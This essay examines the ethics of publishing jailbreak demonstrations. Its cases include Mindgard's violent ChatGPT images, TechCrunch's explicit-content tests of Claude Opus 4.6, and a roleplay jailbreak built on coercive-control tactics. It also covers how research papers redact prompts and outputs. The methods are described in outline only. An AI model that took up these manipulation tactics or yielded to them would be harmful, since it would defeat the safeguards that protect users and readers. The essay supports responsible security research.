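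Bianchi (2008), in *Indexicals, speech acts and pornography*, accepted that context matters but argued that Saul had picked the wrong context. Suppose a man expects his wife home at five and leaves a note asking her to meet him in two hours. If she gets back at nine, the note still means seven o'clock, because its meaning depends on the time he expected her to read it, provided she could work that out. Bianchi concluded that if a pornographer makes a film to subordinate women, and makes that intention plain, no well-meaning viewer can turn it into something else.

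Bianchi's reply applies more strongly to some publishers of jailbreak examples than to others. Nobody at Mindgard set out to make pornography, and the image generator had no intentions of the kind she describes. Only the researcher was addressing an audience, and the post openly presented the pictures as evidence of a failure. So even on Bianchi's account, Mindgard's post seems to report degradation rather than carry it out. A researcher who copies an image from a forum where somebody made it to humiliate women is in a weaker position, because the maker's intention still matters when the image is republished.

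Other philosophers think Langton's argument fails at an earlier step. *Be What I Say* (2017), for example, a later essay on authority in pornography, rejects her use of Austin, and its author had already argued that an illocutionary act can't bring about subordination. Authority is another difficulty. A judge's words imprison people because the judge holds an office, and it is unclear what office a pornographer holds. A picture that OpenAI prohibits and Mindgard condemns has even less authority behind it. Langton's argument may therefore explain what is wrong with some of the material without showing that a critical publisher repeats the wrong.

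### Quoting and using

Saul's sign example resembles an older distinction between using words and quoting them. A newspaper that quotes a politician's insult reports it without insulting anyone. A publisher accused of spreading degrading material can likewise say that it only quoted the model's output.

The defense that the publisher is only quoting the content answers the charge of endorsement well, because quotation changes what the publisher is claiming. It answers the charge of causing distress less well, because the reader still sees the same thing. Some people find a slur painful even inside quotation marks. The problem is worse with pictures. A writer can describe a sentence or quote three words of it, but a reproduced photograph of an assault shows the whole assault, however critical the caption is.

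Anyone can also save an image from a careful report and post it alone, where viewers won't know that it was published as evidence. The publisher didn't write the new post but could easily have predicted it. How much blame the publisher deserves depends on how much the report increased access to the image. One more copy makes little difference if the image has already reached everyone likely to want it. But if a researcher generated the image in private, nobody else could have seen it until the researcher put it online, so "I was only quoting" is a poor defence.

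### Shock as a means

Publishers may reply that they regret the distress but accept it as a consequence of informing people. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, sets conditions for when such a reply is adequate. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act is permissible in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad.

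The usual example of the doctrine of double effect is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some neighbours will die. Another pilot bombs the neighbours' houses to terrify the enemy into surrendering. Both may kill the same number of people, but the doctrine can excuse only the first pilot, because that plan would have worked just as well if the neighbours had been away.

Critics of provocative demonstrations compare researchers who shock people to the pilot who intended to cause terror. If a jailbreak report works by appalling its readers, their distress is a means to its purpose, not a side effect. Some defenders of publication invite this criticism. The mbgsec essay called for "visceral" examples of what attackers can do with AI agents, and examples are visceral only if they provoke strong feelings.

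The natural reply is that people are persuaded by the model's failure. An engineer who has seen a thousand provocative pictures and feels nothing can still recognise that the filter should have stopped this one. The report would convince an audience of only such engineers, so the proof doesn't depend on causing distress.

That seems right when the publisher wants to prove that the failure happened, but it is less convincing when the publisher wants to put pressure on the company. A picture that embarrasses OpenAI into acting does so because the public is disgusted and blames OpenAI, so a publisher with that aim relies on the disgust. A harder case falls between these two, where the publisher wants readers to understand how bad the output is. Readers may find it hard to fully grasp that a picture is degrading without feeling some revulsion, in which case the distress is partly a means even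 to honest understanding.

Relying on distress isn't always wrong, however. Many governments print photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets because they are unpleasant, and few people think this treats smokers as terror bombers treat civilians. The distress is small, and it serves the people who feel it. Readers who knowingly open a disturbing report have also agreed to be disturbed, unlike the victims of bombing. So the doctrine and Feinberg's test of avoidability both count most strongly against publishers who push shocking images at people who haven't chosen to see them.

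### Giving the material a larger audience

Journalists faced a similar decision when extremists began producing offensive material to get into the news. For *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mainly about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists around the 2016 US presidential election. The reporters all recognised that even critical coverage could do damage. Publicity can make fringe figures more influential, encourage further harassment and get people used to views that once shocked them. Phillips therefore advises against round-ups of the worst racist or misogynist remarks with little commentary, because they give abusers a bigger platform even if the writer means to condemn the remarks. Posting a gallery of the foulest obtainable outputs on a security blog, with a sentence of disapproval at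 the top, does much the same thing.

The same reporters also worried that if they kept quiet, another journalist might cover the story badly, the public might miss a chance to learn something, and readers might come to think of abuse as an abstraction rather than something that happens to particular people. Phillips therefore recommends asking whether a story has already spread beyond the group where it started, whether coverage would do some social good, and whether it could do harm, for instance by retraumatising people or giving them something to imitate.

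The tests give mixed results in Mindgard's case. ChatGPT users were already sharing the comic prompt, but there is little sign that the violent version had spread before Mindgard wrote about it, so a journalist applying the test of prior spread might have waited. Publication had a real social benefit, because customers learned that changing a word or two in a popular joke prompt could produce pictures of sexual abuse. The possible harm to readers came much more from the pictures than from the news that they existed.

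Phillips interviewed experienced people about what they think happens, but the interviews didn't measure the effect of any story. The comparison with extremists is also imperfect, because white nationalists wanted coverage and changed their behaviour to get it, while an image generator has no cause to promote. Some people who write jailbreaks do want an audience, though, and publishing their names and work rewards them. The publisher then shares responsibility for the attention as well as the distress.

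### A prompt that re-enacts abuse

Ackles and Whitson argue in *Blind Compliance* (November 2026) that some jailbreaks are disturbing in themselves, whatever the model outputs. They examine a popular one that casts the model as a woman infatuated with the user and presents any refusal as a betrayal of their relationship. The prompt would set up that relationship whether the user asked for a cake recipe or malicious code.

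Ackles and Whitson first argue that a conversation with a chatbot is a social exchange. Experiments in the 1990s showed that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers even though they know computers have no human motives. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours answers that please the user. The jailbreak exploits this training with threats of abandonment, constant monitoring, rules about how to behave and declarations of love. Ackles and Whitson match these tactics to those in the sociologist Evan Stark's account of how abusive men control their partners, leaving out the ones in his account that require a body. They conclude that the exchange re-enacts sexual coercive control rather than merely resembling it.

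They say that this doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious or suffers, and they make no claim about the intentions or moral character of anyone who writes or uses a jailbreak. These limits are sensible, but the description alone doesn't show that the jailbreak is wrong. Two actors who perform an abusive marriage on stage re-enact its structure every night, and nobody thinks this alone is wrong. To condemn the jailbreak, someone would also need to argue that it trains users to treat real partners this way, that it demeans women, or that the model's interests count after all. A close reading of one document can't establish any of these claims.

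The argument still matters to publishers because it reverses the usual view that a prompt is safer to show than its output. If Ackles and Whitson are right, a researcher who withholds every obscene output but prints the prompt has circulated a script for controlling a woman through fear. A reader whose partner has controlled them this way may find the prompt harder to read than the pornography it was meant to produce.

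### When the point depends on the words

Ackles and Whitson still reprinted parts of the jailbreak, which was already in circulation. In their ethics statement, they considered that drawing attention to the link with coercive control might help people write more effective jailbreaks, but thought it more likely to give security researchers a new way to look at the problem. They identified the jailbreak's writer because he publicly takes credit and describes his jailbreaking as research.

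Their other reason, that they couldn't make the argument without the text, directly answers the claim that publishers could always make the same point without the material. That claim is true of some points but not others. Most of a company's customers need only a written description to learn that a chatbot produced a picture of torture. But readers can't check a claim about how a particular text manipulates its target without seeing the language. If they were told only that the jailbreak uses love as a threat, they would have to trust the interpretation in dispute.

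Even so, the need to publish some of the text doesn't justify publishing all of it. Short quotations might have been enough to show each tactic, although they would have made it harder to see how the tactics reinforce one another. This reason for publishing the content also doesn't apply to most other demonstrations. Someone showing that a filter missed a violent image isn't interpreting the image, and has no comparable need to show it to every reader.

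## The case for publishing only part of the evidence

People between the two camps would decide separately whether to publish the prompt, the method, the output and the statistics, based on who needs each one and when.

The company that makes the model needs the exact prompt immediately, because it can't easily fix a failure it can't reproduce. Peer reviewers need enough of the output to check that the researcher scored it fairly. Parents and employers need a plain description of the failure and some idea of how often it happens, but may never need the prompt. A researcher could therefore send the prompt to the company first, then show the outputs to reviewers, and later publish a description with a count of the failures. Deciding who may see more than the public does is harder, as is giving the public good reason to believe the result without seeing all the evidence.

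### What researchers publish and what they keep back

Academic researchers often explain these decisions in an ethics statement, and some publish little except totals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how testers measure jailbreak success, gives aggregate results and no usable harmful answers. *ASCII Attack* (2026) also reports totals, and its printed examples contain placeholders. The researchers keep the models' answers on university storage because many contain details that somebody could act on.

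*TRAP* (2026), which presents a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically, includes a few short excerpts to explain why judges disagreed about some of the results. This is hard to explain without showing any of the words. The researchers masked the dangerous details and marked where they cut text, so readers at least know that something is missing.

Researchers who test image generators disagree about whether to withhold the pictures or the prompts. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, released every jailbreak prompt but only some of the images. *JANUS* (2026) omits or generalises the details of its attack but prints a gallery of the results. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) censors the explicit pictures and also withholds prompts that people could reuse against commercial products.

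A few papers show some readers more than others, as *The Trojan Example* did with its peer reviewers. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) has a public archive of scores and a restricted one with selected test material and the models' exact answers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) shares its database of successful prompts only with the affected companies. *ADVERSA* offers its unpublished prompts to researchers who want to repeat the work.

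The table compares nine of these papers. A dash means that the ethics statement mentions nothing of the kind.

| Paper | Made public | Kept back | Available to selected readers | Developer told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Aggregate results | Usable harmful answers | – | – |
| *ASCII Attack* | Aggregate results, analysis code | Harmful prompts and answers | Materials on request for "bona fide research" | – |
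| *TRAP* | Aggregate results, core code, short masked excerpts | Full collection of successful attacks | – | – |
| Mukhopadhyay | All jailbreak prompts, some images | Most sensitive images | Says a full audit would need controlled access | Yes, before submission |
| *JANUS* | Gallery of images | Specific attack details | – | – |
| *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* | Censored images, materials for replication | Harmful and company-specific prompts | – | Yes, OpenAI and Google |
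| *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* | Scores, a blurred illustration | Exact harmful answers | Restricted archive of test material and answers | – |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | Findings and general method | Full database of successful prompts | Database, for affected companies only | Yes |
| *ADVERSA* | Results, general types of jailbreak | Exact prompts, two test objectives | Prompts on request; summaries of the objectives for verified safety researchers | No |

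### Whether the reasons are consistent

Researchers usually say they withhold material to prevent harm, but they don't always say which harm. Covering the pictures in Mukhopadhyay's paper spares readers, which is a good reason to do it, but it does little to stop misuse, because anyone with the prompts can try to make new pictures. *JANUS* instead leaves out the attack details, which may slow down an imitator, but its gallery exposes readers to whatever the attack produced. Either choice could be right for the material in question, but readers can't judge it without knowing which harm the researcher was trying to prevent.

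Mukhopadhyay's redactions are also uneven. The paper covers nudity in red but displays a fake newspaper story that makes scandalous claims about an American president. The nude picture may upset readers, but the fake story concerns a real person and could deceive people if somebody cut it out and posted it. This choice suggests more concern with what looks indecent than with what could do damage.

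*ADVERSA* has a different problem. Its author did not report the jailbreaks to any of the companies, arguing that the general types were well known and exploited no new technical flaw. Yet the paper withholds the exact wording because it might help attackers. Both claims can be true, since it still takes work to turn a known type of jailbreak into a working prompt. But if the wording would save an attacker work, it would probably help the companies too, and sending it would have taken almost no effort.

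*ContextualJailbreak* is more coherent. The researchers listed the people their work might affect, including developers, ordinary users and the research team itself, and gave the prompts to the companies that could use them to make repairs. They admitted that somebody might adapt the general ideas anyway. They also said it would be better to restrict further release if later evidence showed that publication did more harm than good. That policy is sensible for a database, but it can't undo the release of a paper that people have already read.

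Two other teams limited what they published without losing much evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, built a safeguard for image generators and a set of prompts to test it. They released the prompts, labelled by type of risk, but no unsafe pictures. Little is lost, because anyone testing another generator will produce new pictures anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) keeps pictures out of its main text and puts 12 examples in an appendix, with the explicit areas blurred and the original request printed beside each. Readers can judge roughly whether the model followed the request without seeing every detail.

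Reporting a jailbreak to the developer can be difficult. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* reported its findings on 24 August 2026 through OpenAI's content-reporting form and a feedback tool in one of Google's products. By 15 September neither company had sent a substantive reply. A report may achieve even less for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers. All 11 models in *ASCII Attack* were downloadable, and the researchers ran ten of them locally.

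An ethics statement can also be little more than a formality. Security researchers interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said that reviewers depend heavily on what authors tell them. One thought a reviewer could establish whether a paper discussed the ethical issues, but not whether the research was ethical. Others feared that compulsory statements would produce stock phrases with little thought behind them. Much of the statement in *JANUS* is a general appeal for responsibility, and the stated purpose of the gallery is to demonstrate further how well the attack works, which doesn't explain why readers needed to see the pictures.

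### Testing with a harmless substitute

A researcher can sometimes avoid offensive output by using a substitute target, a harmless output that a model is supposed to refuse. One proposal, from an online forum post, is for companies to name such targets and publicly promise to prevent them. A company might announce that its model will never draw the chief executive kissing an elephant. Anyone who got the model to draw it could post the picture, which would embarrass the company without anyone having to publish pornography. For academics who wanted a more dignified example, the company could promise that its chatbot would never write a story set in Victorian England.

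The post addresses a real difficulty in proving that a company has lost control of its model. The most convincing evidence is an output the company has clearly tried hard to prevent, but many such outputs are illegal or harmful. A university employee who published racist jokes as proof might be fired. Safe examples, such as getting a chatbot to swear at its programmers, prove little and embarrass nobody.

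For the scheme to work, the company would have to put the same effort into preventing the substitute as into preventing real harms. Otherwise it could add a filter that blocked every elephant and leave its other safeguards as weak as before. The substitute should also be about as hard to prevent as the harmful output, and success against one should predict success against the other. The post suggested naming a broad target or several different ones, and letting a third party publish the results. But outsiders would still struggle to find out how much effort the company had put into each target.

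One reader objected that companies would be pretending that trivial things were safety problems, when security work should focus on real threats. The author replied that a company that can stop its model from producing one thing is better placed to stop it from producing another. This is plausible if the same general training prevents both, but less so for products that use separate classifiers, since one that detects elephants may have nothing in common with one that detects sexual violence.

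Another reader suggested asking for dangerous information that is easily found elsewhere. The author thought this would embarrass companies less, because they could say the information was already public. The author also wondered whether an output has to be really harmful to put pressure on a company. The elephant example suggests that it doesn't always, but a joke would lose its effect after a few repetitions.

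In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that child-safety organisations recommend, which is to remove pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. Removing only abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine things it has seen separately. Law and ethics ruled out experiments with the real material, so the researchers used a substitute and tested whether models trained on filtered data could still produce a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable somebody is and whether the person looks like a child.

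The researchers first tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in pictures and captions. The best detected about 94 per cent of pictures of children, which would leave millions undetected in the largest training collections. They then trained models with and without filtering and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For example, a one-in-five chance per attempt becomes a 93 per cent chance over 12 attempts.

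In the experiment, 12 or fewer prompts were enough to give a high probability of producing an image of a child wearing glasses even after filtering, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering offered no protection once somebody could retrain the model. It also made innocent images, such as pictures of playgrounds, harder to produce.

The study is strong evidence that a model trained on imperfectly filtered data can still depict children and combine them with another concept, but weaker evidence that it would combine them as readily with sexual content. Some of the children left in the training data probably wore glasses, while hopefully few appeared in sexual images. Commercial products may also have safeguards that specifically detect nudity, and generating images of children with glasses wouldn't test those safeguards.

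Substitutes also don't show how bad the real output is. If Mindgard had made ChatGPT break a promise about elephants, readers would have learned that a safeguard could fail, but not that the result could be unrequested pictures of torture. Researchers can choose a substitute only for a failure they already have in mind, so the method is much better for checking known safeguards than for finding unexpected failures.

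### How to show a passage that has to appear

Sometimes a researcher will need to print some of the harmful output. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, wrote guidance for people who study language with computers. They say that giving no examples is the best way to reduce harm, but accept that researchers sometimes need examples to explain a method or a problem. They recommend four steps:

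- Preview: warn readers before they reach the material.
- Distance: make it obvious that the words are not the researcher's own.
- Disclaim: correct false claims and, where appropriate, say where the text came from.
- Respect: protect the dignity and privacy of the people the text describes.

They also supply a checklist called HarmCheck, where researchers record what they did at each step. They compare the guidance to safety rules for handling poisons in a chemistry laboratory, and hope it will start a discussion instead of becoming another form to fill in.

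*The Menlo Report* (2012) is broader. A working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the Belmont Report, the 1979 ethical guide to medical and behavioural research, for computing. The Menlo Report's first principle is respect for persons, including people who are affected by the research but aren't its subjects. Beneficence means identifying likely harms and benefits, then reducing the harms and increasing the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. The group added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and results.

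Suppose a bank says its customer-service chatbot will never produce sexual material. A researcher called Anna persuades it, over 30 messages, to write three pages of explicit fiction about two adults. The chatbot uses an ethnic slur to describe one of them, an immigrant cleaner. Anna wants to prove that the bank's claim is false.

Respect for persons requires her to consider both readers and the people the slur insults. Kirk and colleagues recommend a clear warning at least a page before the passage, so that readers can decide whether to continue. She should also replace the slur with a placeholder and check that neither character has a real person's name. *Moral Combat* describes a similar precaution, in which the researchers read all 219 test prompts and found nothing that identified anyone.

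To create distance, Anna should set the passage apart and label it as the chatbot's writing. Kirk and colleagues suggest grey text or a watermark across the example. A watermark stays on the passage even if somebody posts a screenshot without the rest of the report. A disclaimer matters more for false medical claims than for fiction, but she should still give the date and, if she knows it, the chatbot's version.

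Beneficence means considering what each part of the transcript would add. Customers would benefit from knowing that the bank's claim is false, and two explicit sentences would be enough to illustrate this. The rest of the three pages would add very little, because she isn't offering a close reading like the one in *Blind Compliance*. The two sentences are unlikely to help anyone do harm. Her 30 messages need more thought, because somebody might reuse them to write a sexual story about a colleague. *The Menlo Report* says researchers must explain plausible risks themselves rather than leave outside reviewers to find them.

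Justice affects when Anna should publish. *The Menlo Report* points out that attackers may exploit a published flaw faster than developers can repair it, so she should give the bank her messages first and allow it some time to fix the problem. She should also consider whom her demonstration harms. She gets credit and customers are warned, but immigrant readers are insulted. Omitting the slur avoids most of that harm without weakening her proof. If her point were that the chatbot is racist, she would have to say plainly what kind of insult it used, but she still wouldn't need to print the word.

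To respect the law, Anna must check the bank's terms of use and any relevant obscenity law. *The Menlo Report* recommends that researchers document their data and make them available for legitimate purposes. This is in tension with Kirk and colleagues' preference for few examples, but the report allows controls on access. Anna could publish a description, the number of attempts and successes, and two sentences without the slur. She could store the full transcript securely and let an independent expert read it.

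Another careful researcher might print one sentence or five, because neither guide specifies how much offence a small gain in credibility is worth. But printing all three pages would be hard to justify under either guide.

### What a warning label can do

Kirk and colleagues recommended content warnings despite research suggesting that warnings can reinforce harm, because they thought it was probably worth telling readers what to expect. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2024) later combined the existing studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* and found that warnings had no effect on how people felt after seeing negative material, but made them more anxious beforehand.

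The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* reports that the meta-analysis covered 12 studies. Nine measured people's reactions to the material, and five measured their anxiety before seeing it. Across five studies that measured avoidance, people who saw a warning viewed the material about as often as people who didn't. Bridgland and colleagues called the evidence on avoidance mixed because in some circumstances warnings made people more likely to look.

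Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes another study led by Bridgland, in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week of the warnings they came across in everyday life. Nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning looked at the content anyway, saying they did so out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the content.

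These studies weren't about jailbreak reports, whose readers may behave differently. Still, publishers shouldn't assume that a warning prevents distress. If most people click through, a gallery of 20 violent pictures will upset nearly as many readers with a warning as without one. Publishers should decide how many pictures to show on the assumption that most readers will see them.

Labels are still worth using because they give people a choice. Someone who reads a clear label and clicks out of curiosity has a weaker complaint under Feinberg's test of avoidability. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* argues that warnings can help people make an informed decision even if they don't reduce distress. It adds that the meta-analysis defined warnings narrowly, excluding labels such as film ratings. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions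 Related to Self-Harm Content*, participants said that blurring and warnings let them choose what to view, and one described scrolling past. Participants stressed that warnings had to mention self-harm or suicide specifically.

Vague labels may even attract people. Bridgland suggests that a short warning such as "TW" makes people want to find out what they are missing. A specific label such as "Image of a sexual assault, computer-generated, face blurred" leaves less to wonder about than "disturbing content". A written description before the picture would also help, because readers who only wanted to know what the model had produced could stop there.

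### Redaction can hide weak evidence

When researchers withhold the output, readers have to trust the score. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* shows why that can be hard. The researchers compared their automated judge with human labels and found that the two agreed 80 per cent of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.594 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found no pattern in the errors that would change their conclusions. But the public archive contains only the scores, so readers can't tell which verdicts a person would have disputed.

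A high jailbreak score may also mean less than it seems to. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that an evaluator measures whether an answer meets a set standard, not whether it could help anyone do harm. The researchers therefore say that teams handling sensitive outputs should keep what an auditor would need. Their study covered only three models and 50 prompts, but this point doesn't depend on its size. If a tester counts every mention of sex as a failure, a report that withholds the answers can lead readers to think they were more explicit than they were.

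Mukhopadhyay admits that withholding images makes his results harder for outsiders to audit. His abstract gives a success rate of 100 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL, while a later comparison gives 65.9 per cent. The two figures may cover different numbers of attempts. An AI model judged which attempts succeeded, and outsiders can't check its judgements against the full set of images. They can rerun the published prompts, though a commercial model may have changed by then.

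Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, show how researchers can partly make up for withholding evidence by reporting their mistakes. They compared harmful requests with supposedly harmless versions, then found that one of the harmless versions was still harmful and another was malformed. They identified both, removed them from the final comparisons and reported that no effect changed by more than 0.81 percentage points. They also printed outlines of their four prompt templates. Anyone can download the models they tested, so other teams can repeat the work on them.

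Researchers who publish no harmful text can still publish their scoring rules, as *TRAP* does, and report how many attacks failed and how they chose their examples. They could also describe a random sample of, say, twenty outputs in a sentence each. Readers would learn more from that about what a model usually produces than from one blurred picture chosen because it was the worst.

### Who gets to see the rest

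Giving the full record to vetted readers helps only if the right people can get vetted. *ASCII Attack* offers materials for "bona fide research", and *ADVERSA* reserves some details for "verified" safety researchers. In both cases people have to apply to the researchers, who can therefore influence who checks their work, and access ends if nobody answers the requests. A professor will probably qualify, but a freelance journalist or a hobbyist such as Pliny may not, even though hobbyists find many of the jailbreaks.

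*ContextualJailbreak* shares its prompts only with the affected companies. This makes sense for repairs, since only those companies can make them. It works badly when a company disputes the finding, because the company has the best evidence and a reason to play the finding down, while its customers have only a summary.

An independent archive with published rules would be fairer. It could admit journalists and unaffiliated testers as well as academics, and let somebody other than the researcher decide who qualifies. Less formally, researchers can show the evidence to somebody readers already trust, as when Axios examined Mindgard's prompt for Grok. The forum post about substitute targets similarly suggests that testers show an output to trusted people, who then vouch for it.

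Both methods still require the public to rely on someone else's judgment, and a witness may be careless or too friendly with the researcher. For two sentences of fictional erotica, that loss of openness is probably worse than the offence that printing them would cause. Restricted access is easier to justify for a working prompt that could be used against real people. It doesn't work for images that are illegal to possess, because vetted readers can't lawfully hold them either.

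## Whether a sexual output proves a safety weakness

A sexual jailbreak example is weak evidence of a wider safety problem. People who publish one usually want readers to conclude that the safeguards must be weak because the model produced something the company forbids, and that somebody could probably get something much worse the same way. But companies may forbid erotica for reasons that have little to do with danger, and they may guard information about weapons far more carefully than love scenes.

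### Forbidden and dangerous

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT would support erotica within a few months. This prompted Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), to test how readily six models would write it. He first made a plain request, which GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, refused. Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek Chat V3 complied, and DeepSeek also offered to write a racier version.

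If a company lets its model write erotica, erotica from that model isn't evidence of any failure. Under the policy Altman described, a passage that embarrassed OpenAI in October would become an ordinary answer a few months later, though it would be no more or less dangerous. So before concluding anything about a chatbot's safeguards from an erotic passage, a reader needs to know whether the company allowed erotica at the time.

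Woolf also tried two sets of instructions meant to override the refusals. The milder set changed nothing. The stronger one sometimes worked on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Haiku 4.5 still refused. His post included the instructions but not the erotica, and it linked to a notebook of the tests that he marked as unsuitable for work. He said he published because many people don't know that users can get even the most popular and carefully trained models to break their rules. The tests support that modest claim. He didn't argue that a model that writes erotica would also help somebody build a bomb.

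Anthropic's rule was stricter. Begeek's *Claude* (2026), a French article about a test by the news site TechCrunch, reports that in August 2026 the company prohibited erotic chat, explicit sex acts and material about sexual fantasies. But Anthropic had said in July that prohibited content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes responds to the mildest cases only by increasing its monitoring. As with substitute targets, a breach proves little unless the company tried hard to prevent it. An erotic output from Claude shows that the product doesn't always follow Anthropic's rule, but not that Anthropic's best efforts to enforce the rule failed.

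Erotica can still do harm when the reader is a child. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 3 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had used Claude. Colorado recently passed a law that requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and, if they know that a user is a minor, to prevent the chatbot from producing explicit sexual content. A passage that is a trivial breach when an adult receives it could put the company in legal trouble if the reader is 14. Erotica written for a self-declared adult does not show what the product does when the user seems to be a child, so a researcher worried about children would do better to test that.

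### Ten requests to Claude Opus 4.6

TechCrunch tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had launched in February 2026. According to Begeek, the model complied with all ten direct requests for explicit sexual content. Ten requests is a small sample, but a model that complied less than 74 per cent of the time would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of complying with all ten.

An independent researcher in Britain had also developed a technique that took several exchanges and worked in five separate tests. In another scenario, the model refused at first but complied once the tester applied the technique.

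The direct requests are the stronger evidence that Anthropic didn't enforce its rule, but the weaker evidence that anyone can defeat its safeguards, because nobody had to get around anything. A school that chose Claude because of the published rule would have good reason to complain. The scenario in which the model refused before it complied is better evidence of whether Anthropic could stop a determined attacker, though it was a single case.

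The newer models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted the technique. This narrows the finding, but it still matters because many people used the older model, Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, recorded about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August. Anthropic was still offering the model in November and said it would not retire it before 5 February 2027 (Dubach, 2026). The claim "Claude writes pornography on request" was therefore true of a heavily used model but misleading about the ones Anthropic was recommending, and a screenshot can easily leave out which model it came from.

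Haiku 4.5 is also on Begeek's list of affected models, although it had refused everything Woolf tried ten months earlier. A refusal is no better proof than a success, because it shows only that one attempt failed.

Anthropic replied that sexual and romantic uses made up less than 0.1 per cent of conversations, according to its own research from the year before. It also said that failures of this kind don't prove that similar ones exist for far more dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks and biology. The percentage is mostly irrelevant, since a rule can be badly enforced even if few people test it. The second claim matters much more, because if Anthropic is right, the usual argument fails at its last step, where it infers dangerous failures from sexual ones.

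### Whether a weakness carries over to weapons

Anthropic's own testing gives some support to its reply. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, describes separate safeguards for biology and cyberattacks. For the cyber safeguards, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on the problem of classifiers blocking innocent requests. It was willing to annoy some paying customers to keep attackers out. Its priorities for erotica are plainly different, since it sometimes responds only by monitoring more closely.

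The test results for Opus 5.5 also moved in different directions. In long conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. On single questions, it gave slightly more harmful answers, mainly about illegal drugs, while its results on child safety stayed about the same. These results would tend to rise and fall together if one underlying quality determined how well a model resisted every kind of request. Since they didn't, a tester can't judge a model's overall safety by whether it writes erotica.

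But the same document also supports the other side. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, without the extra safeguards used in the public product. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The public product's safety therefore depends a good deal on those safeguards, and the model's own training provides less protection than a customer might assume.

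That suggests a more limited version of the demonstrators' argument. Someone who gets a model to write erotica has shown that prompting can overcome its training. The same approach might work for other requests that only training blocks, perhaps requests for harassing messages to an ex-partner. For biological weapons, the attacker would also have to get past classifiers that the sexual example did not test. The limited argument is plausible, but outsiders rarely know which subjects have separate classifiers, so they should test other subjects before claiming that the weakness extends to them.

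Passing a sexual test can mislead people as well. Opus 4.7 resisted the technique in TechCrunch's report, but *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security vendor 0DIN had 130 jailbreaks that worked on it. The number fell to 91 for Opus 4.8 and to 11 for Claude Fable 5, although 0DIN lost access to Fable before finishing its tests. These are a vendor's counts of its own collection, and they don't show how serious each output was. Still, anyone who judged Opus 4.7 by the erotica technique alone would have thought it much better protected than it was.

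### What Mindgard's critics disputed

All of this assumes that a demonstration shows what its publisher claims. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, many readers of Mindgard's June post about ChatGPT thought its demonstration did not.

Some critics denied that there was any weakness to report. They said that gore is easy to find online and that getting it from ChatGPT was no different from searching for it on Google. One compared language models to a library that holds the Marquis de Sade's books. Another couldn't think of any clear or likely harm from the jailbreak but strongly disliked the model's ability to make such pictures, and trusted that intuition more than reason alone. Someone replied that people who have lived through violence might come across the images without warning. OpenAI prohibits such pictures and says that it filters them, so a failure of the filter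 is worth reporting, even though the critics were right that a picture of an invented corpse gives nobody a new ability to hurt people.

A sharper complaint was that the prompts were leading. Mindgard's headline suggested that ChatGPT produced the images spontaneously, but some of the prompts hinted at violent content or named it. One reader argued that a model that responds to such prompts with violence is working as designed. Defenders answered that the first prompt gave no direction about content, and that the later ones only showed how much worse the results could get. One added that if a prompt did ask for gore, OpenAI should have rejected it.

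Who is right depends on which claim Mindgard was making. Leading prompts don't weaken the claim that OpenAI's filters let through pictures of torture, because a filter is supposed to stop people who ask for forbidden things. But any hint in a prompt weakens the claim that ChatGPT tends towards violence by itself, so only results from the neutral prompt are much use as evidence for it. Mindgard wanted to make both claims, and a gallery that mixes the two kinds of prompt makes it easy to mistake evidence that the filters failed for evidence that ChatGPT tends towards violence.

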